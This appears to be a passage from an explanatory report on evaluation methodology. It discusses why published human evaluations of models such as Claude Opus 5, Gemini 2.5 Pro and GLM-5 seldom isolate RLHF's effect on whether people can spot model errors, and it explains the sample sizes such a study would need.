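Published human evaluations of current models seldom isolate the effect of RLHF. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5, the company Dyno Therapeutics scored the model's attempts to predict how RNA sequences would perform and to design better ones. Dyno had previously given the task to 57 people with relevant expertise. Opus 5's average score beat at least three quarters of them on both parts, and one of its prediction attempts beat the best human score. Dyno compared the results with unpublished laboratory measurements, so convincing prose could not raise the score. The test measured the model's ability but did not examine whether readers could find its errors.

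Anthropic's system card gives results for the final version of Opus 5 unless it states otherwise. The company ran its automated biological tests on several versions from different points in training but reported the highest score for each test, which doesn't show what any stage contributed. Google reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 122 points higher on Chatbot Arena than its Gemini 1.5 counterpart, enough to win about 67% of decisive votes. That gain likewise combines the effects of everything Google changed between the two generations.

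*PLURAL* (2026) used human raters to compare a culturally tuned model with its untuned version, but they judged which answers they preferred, not which were wrong. No study from 2026 appears to have asked people to find errors in a leading model's outputs from before and after RLHF. Developers could run such a study, since they already save versions of their models during training. But the sequence of training stages makes it harder to choose which versions to compare. GLM-5, for instance, goes through several kinds of reinforcement learning and then learns from its own earlier versions to recover skills it has lost.

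High accuracy also makes false-positive rates harder to measure. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates on about 100 questions that both versions of a model had got wrong. If a current model fails 10% of questions before RLHF and 5% afterwards, both versions can fail together on at most 5%. Researchers would then need at least 2,000 questions with reliable answers to find 100 that qualify, or a smaller set of much harder questions, for which reliable answers are harder to get.
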